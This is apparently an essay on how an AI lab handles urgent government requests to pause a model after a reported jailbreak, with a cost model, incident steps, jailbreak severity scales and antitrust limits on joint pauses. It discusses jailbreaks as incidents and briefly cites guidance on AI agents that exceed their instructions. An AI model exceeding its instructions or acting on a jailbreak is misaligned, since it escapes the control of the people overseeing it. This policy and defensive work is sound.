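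The dismissals make an evaluator's work harder whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may check with a manager before answering a question. The November agreement gave METR an official role at OpenAI, which should make ordinary conversations safer for staff. It helps less when an employee wants to raise something outside the agreed scope, where a company would be most likely to keep bad news.

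## How should a lab answer an urgent security request?

Outside evaluators and candid employees help most when a lab has weeks to listen to them. If an official asks on a Friday afternoon for a model to be offline by evening, the lab has only hours to respond. It can comply first and contest the request later, act only on a formal order, or cooperate under certain conditions.

### Three ways to answer

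One argument for complying first is that officials may have intelligence they cannot describe on an open phone line. Taking a model offline for a week loses the lab a week's sales, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. Complying also lets the lab decide which features to switch off and what to tell customers, and it may avoid a licence requirement that only Commerce can lift. A lab has few ways to challenge an export control letter in court, so it gives up little by not waiting for one. OpenAI agreed to an informal request over GPT-5.6 and released the model to everyone 13 days after its preview began.

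The main objection to complying first and contesting the request later is that the challenge may never happen. If a lab withdraws its model voluntarily, there is no order for a judge to review, and officials who have what they wanted have no reason to hurry. Two of the phone companies that agreed to help the NSA in October 2001 were still helping more than five years later. The lab also loses its best chance to ask for something in return, because officials want its help most before it has given any.

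The case for acting only on a formal order is that Congress gave particular officials emergency powers with conditions attached. A lab that asks for an order promises to obey once it has one, so it is not refusing. An official then has to name a legal power, sign the demand and answer for it to Congress, and the lab can show customers why their service stopped. When one phone company asked for a court order in 2006, it got one without interrupting the NSA's collection, so requiring a formal order does not always harm security.

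Apple and Yahoo could argue before a judge, but the order an AI lab is most likely to receive is an export control letter, which no judge reviews in advance. The letter may also be much broader than the request. An official who wanted one flaw fixed may bar every foreign national, including the engineers who would fix it. The June order also brought little openness. Just Security noted that the government had not disclosed it, and that Anthropic described it as citing "national security authorities". Officials who fear an attack that night may also think the lab is stalling.

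A lab that cooperates conditionally takes a limited step immediately and asks for evidence, a named authority and an end date in return. This gives officials an option that the American system otherwise lacks, between a polite request and a shutdown. It also fits tit-for-tat, because the lab starts by cooperating and keeps something it can later withhold. Supporters of immediate compliance object that bargaining uses up hours in which attackers may be at work. Supporters of formal orders object that nobody can enforce a condition agreed by phone, that end dates slip, and that nobody outside a private deal can see it.

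The best default is for the lab to restrict the model immediately and attach conditions only to extending the restriction. For example, it could pause the model for 48 hours and say it will need evidence to go further. This deals with the immediate danger and leaves the lab free to refuse an extension. If the lab asks for evidence before pausing, the model stays online while the lab and the government negotiate.

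This default suits requests to switch something off, because the lab can switch it on again. But a lab cannot take back customers' messages, model weights or help with surveillance once it has provided them, so the default does not suit those requests, and the lab has much better reason to insist on an order and to test it in court.

### When refusing costs more than complying

Suppose a lab expects a voluntary withdrawal to last 7 days and an imposed one to last 18 days, as the June controls did. Suppose also that each day offline loses the lab the same amount of business in either case, and that officials send no order if it complies. The lab then loses 7 days of business if it complies and an average of 18p days if it refuses, where p is the chance that officials respond with an order. These losses are equal when p is 7/18, so refusing loses more business on average when the chance of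 an order exceeds about 39 per cent.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumed lengths and on how much business the lab keeps. If the voluntary withdrawal lasted 13 days, as long as OpenAI's limited preview, the threshold would rise to 72 per cent. If the lab instead kept half its business by withdrawing only one feature, the threshold would fall to 19 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out two important effects. Complying may teach officials that a phone call is enough. Let k be the resulting loss, measured in days of lost business. If complying creates a 70 per cent chance of one extra seven-day withdrawal, k is about 5. Refusing may leave people exposed to a real threat. Let h be the chance that the threat is real multiplied by the harm it would do, also in days of lost business. Assume that a voluntary withdrawal would prevent the harm, and that an order would arrive in time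 to prevent it too. In June the order came about four hours after the call that Anthropic's side describes.

Complying now costs 7 + k, and refusing costs 18p + (1 − p)h. As long as h is below 18, refusing costs more when

p > (7 + k − h)/(18 − h)

The table shows that threshold if a successful attack would do harm worth 200 days of the lab's business.

| Cost of the precedent | No real threat | 2% chance the threat is real | 5% chance the threat is real |
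|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 21% | Comply whatever the chance of an order |
| 5 days | 67% | 57% | 25% |
| 10 days | 94% | 93% | 88% |

A lab should often comply with an urgent security request if it sees even a small chance of serious harm, but it should usually refuse if it worries only about precedent. If setting a precedent is as bad for the lab as losing 11 or more days of business, complying is as bad as being ordered offline, and the lab should refuse unless the expected harm exceeds 18 days of business. The harm should matter less to the lab's decision if officials are well informed, because they are more likely to send an order when the threat is real.

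A lab that counts only its own losses will underestimate both the harm of an attack and the harm of setting a precedent by complying. Most of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the lab, so ignoring it makes the lab too quick to refuse. The precedent would also harm rival labs that later receive similar requests, and leaving them out makes complying look better than it is.

A short pause can be better than either refusing or agreeing to a seven-day withdrawal. Ignoring precedent and harm, if two days offline reduce the chance of an order from p to r, the expected time offline is 2 + 18r days, compared with 18p days for refusing. A pause therefore means less expected time offline than refusing if it lowers the chance of an order by more than 11 percentage points, and less than a seven-day withdrawal if r is below 28 per cent. Nobody knows how often a pause would satisfy officials,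 though it might have done so in June.

### The first hours

The lab should first confirm who is asking, for example by calling back on a number it already has, because an impostor could do great damage by persuading it to switch off a model or send details of a flaw. The lab should then find out whether the caller is making a request or announcing an order, which legal power the agency would use, and whether the officials who hold that power agree. A White House adviser may want a model offline before the export control bureau has considered the matter. If an order already exists, the lab needs to know exactly which access it covers, when it takes effect and who can lift it.

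The lab should then ask for the evidence. For a jailbreak, it needs the prompts, the answers, the model version, and the name of anyone who has reproduced the result. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said in June that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. An employee with a security clearance should be available to see any classified evidence. The lab should also search its own inbox for earlier reports of the problem, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak that alarmed officials.

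While those requests are pending, the lab should take a reversible step and state when it will end. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists responses in rising order of severity: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. A lab may also be able to make its filters stricter for a few days. Anthropic had already widened the range of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Widening it further would annoy programmers but keep most of the product running. If the lab cannot tell within an hour or two whether a smaller step works, a 48-hour suspension is safer.

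To keep the end date from sounding like an ultimatum, the lab can propose a meeting several hours before the pause expires and say what would persuade it to extend the pause, such as a successful attack that uses the flaw or a test showing that the fix does not work.

Within an hour of the call, the lab should send officials a short written account of what they asked for, what it has done and where it disagrees, and invite corrections. In June, an email saying "we think this is low-risk, and we have paused the feature until Sunday while we check" would have made it much harder for officials to take an argument about severity as a refusal to fix the flaw. A written account also helps both sides notice a mistake before they begin to retaliate, when it is easiest to forgive. The account should stick to the facts, because a court or a congressional committee may read it.

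The lab also has to separate disputes over facts from disputes over principle, since different people can settle them. Testers can often find out within days whether a jailbreak works, what it unlocks, and whether other models give the same answers. Whether the government should be able to recall a model without a specific law is a question for courts and Congress, which will take longer. When a lab raises both at once, as Anthropic did in its statement of 12 June, officials may think it is using the argument about principle to avoid the factual one.

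Sometimes the lab's real objection is one of principle, so more evidence would not change its answer. Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was mostly of this kind. In such cases the lab should say so immediately, so that officials can look for another supplier or a legal power instead of spending days trying to prove a danger.

### Reviewing the decision and telling others

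Once the pause is in place, the lab should set a date to review it, perhaps 72 hours later and then weekly. At each review it can restore the model, extend the restriction with a new end date, or tell officials that it will continue only under an order. Someone who was not on the first call should lead the review, because those who made the original decision have a reason to defend it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide to incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, recommends checking and strengthening containment before any restart. A lab recovering from a jailbreak could adopt the same rule and have someone outside the team that wrote the fix try to break it.

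A lab should tell its customers first, because they are the first to lose the service. In September 2026 CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from four allied countries published nine pages of advice on what service providers should say during an outage. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* describes the problem as silence, or heavily hedged status pages, that leave customers guessing whether they are under attack. Without describing the flaw, a lab can tell customers that it paused a model at the government's request, which functions have stopped and when it will give the next update. It should first check that no secrecy rule prevents it from mentioning the request.

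The lab should tell independent evaluators about the request the same day and, where the law allows, give them the evidence as well as its own view of it. The evaluators can check whether the danger is real and whether the lab is exaggerating its objections. Involving them also adds a third party to the negotiation between the lab and the government, a limited form of tripartism, although the lab cannot make officials talk to them.

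A lab can wait a day or two before notifying congressional staff, but not until the dispute is over. According to S&P Global, members of Congress learned that no interagency review had preceded the June letter only at a budget hearing in July, more than two weeks after Commerce had lifted the controls. A short notice to the agency's oversight committees, in a classified setting if necessary, would let them ask about such matters while the answers can still affect the outcome. A lab that wants to keep a cooperative relationship with officials can tell them beforehand that it always sends this notice, so that they do not take it as an attack.

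Going to court becomes an option once the government issues an order or clearly threatens punishment. From the start, the lab's lawyers should keep records of calls, emails and test results, and note the 45-day limit for appealing to the export control bureau. They should also check whether the lab must report the incident in California or Europe.

### Preparing before anyone calls

Most of this is possible in an afternoon only if the lab has prepared for it. A lab can give each agency the names of two people who are available at all hours, at least one with a security clearance, to avoid an argument like the one in June over whether officials could reach Amodei. One of the two should have authority to suspend a model for 48 hours without waiting for the chief executive. The lab needs the equivalent names from Commerce, the NSA and the White House, and should update the list whenever an official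 leaves.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend setting severity scores in advance, running drills, and opening channels for outsiders to report incidents. Actions that someone tricked an agent into taking fall outside their guide's main subject, so it does not cover most jailbreaks, but the same preparations would help with one. A useful drill would include the difficulties of a real call, such as an official who cannot share the evidence or a 90-minute deadline.

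Channels for reporting jailbreaks to frontier labs are still poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have concrete ones, according to Adam Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the labs. He and his co-authors write that labs listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes, and do not guarantee that they will act. A researcher who gets no useful reply may go to the government instead. Anthropic has since promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

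Labs should also expect a report soon after each launch. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which works across many kinds of harmful request, within six hours of starting tests. The call about Fable 5 came three days after its release, so the people who can approve a pause should be available during the first week.

The lab and the government could settle much of the argument in advance by agreeing on thresholds for action. Labs' frameworks already set levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers. The forum concedes that these levels are hard to set for cyberattacks. They also measure how capable a model is, not how badly its safeguards have failed,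 so they give no guidance on responding to a jailbreak.

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the June dispute is meant for that purpose. In the early version that Anthropic published in July 2026, assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | A high score | A low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Answers speed up even expert attackers | Public tools or weaker models can do the same |
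| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the rubric seems to understate the danger, for example because there is no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

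A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would count as serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule is sensible for a single finding, but it also means that as more public models acquire a dangerous skill, a jailbreak that unlocks it in any one of them scores as less serious.

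The scale would have narrowed the June dispute but not ended it. Anthropic's tests of weaker models imply a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0, while the officials' account implies high scores on both capability gain and breadth. Both sides would have known that they disagreed about something a tester could check.

A company that grades its own product's flaws has an incentive to grade them leniently, so somebody else should do the scoring in a dispute. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tries it on other companies' models and matches the response to the risk. CNAS's four axes leave out ease of weaponization and add depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply or also for a long agent task. That addition seems worthwhile, because an attacker can do much more with an agent than with one answer.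 In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

The severity levels lead to a decision only once someone attaches a response to each. A lab and the government could agree, for instance, that CJS-2 requires notice within a day, CJS-3 a restriction on the affected feature, and CJS-4 suspension until a fix passes an outside test. Anthropic has firmly committed to a response only for the most severe class, where it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

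### Why labs cannot simply agree on a joint answer

The labs could reduce the pressure on each of them by answering together. If they all insisted on written evidence, officials could not single out one lab for asking, and if they all paused, none would lose customers to a rival. Antitrust law makes this risky, because section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

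A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 shows how little evidence such a claim can rest on. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow development. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint relies largely on Amodei's 12 September essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and on approving replies that the other companies' leaders posted that day. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one.

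*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They want triple damages. Their allegations may fail, but a lab's lawyers now have to assume that a friendly post about a rival's pause could be cited in a complaint.

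The suit's plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A lab that decides alone to accept an official's request therefore faces much less legal risk than one that first checks what its rivals will do. If officials make the same request of three labs, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography, each lab should reply separately and should not ask officials to pass on the others' answers.

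The complaint also stresses that no agency had compelled the companies' conduct. That gives a lab another reason to prefer a formal order if officials want several competitors to act together, since informal encouragement offers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval did not excuse oil companies that had raised prices together.

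A general antitrust exemption is unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support one. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust relief (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading companies from competition with one another.

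Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another pointed to *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected an argument that price competition between engineers would endanger the public. A court could likewise reject a lab's defense that a joint pause made people safer.

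Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law still allows some joint work. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. Both take too long for an urgent request, so labs would have to apply before a crisis. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors. Members that follow the agreed terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

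The shared severity scale probably carries little risk, because labs can describe jailbreaks the same way and still decide separately how to respond. A promise by all the labs to withdraw their models at CJS-3 would be much riskier. If the government wants such a rule, it could adopt the scale and set the required response itself. Each lab would then be following the law instead of an agreement with its rivals.
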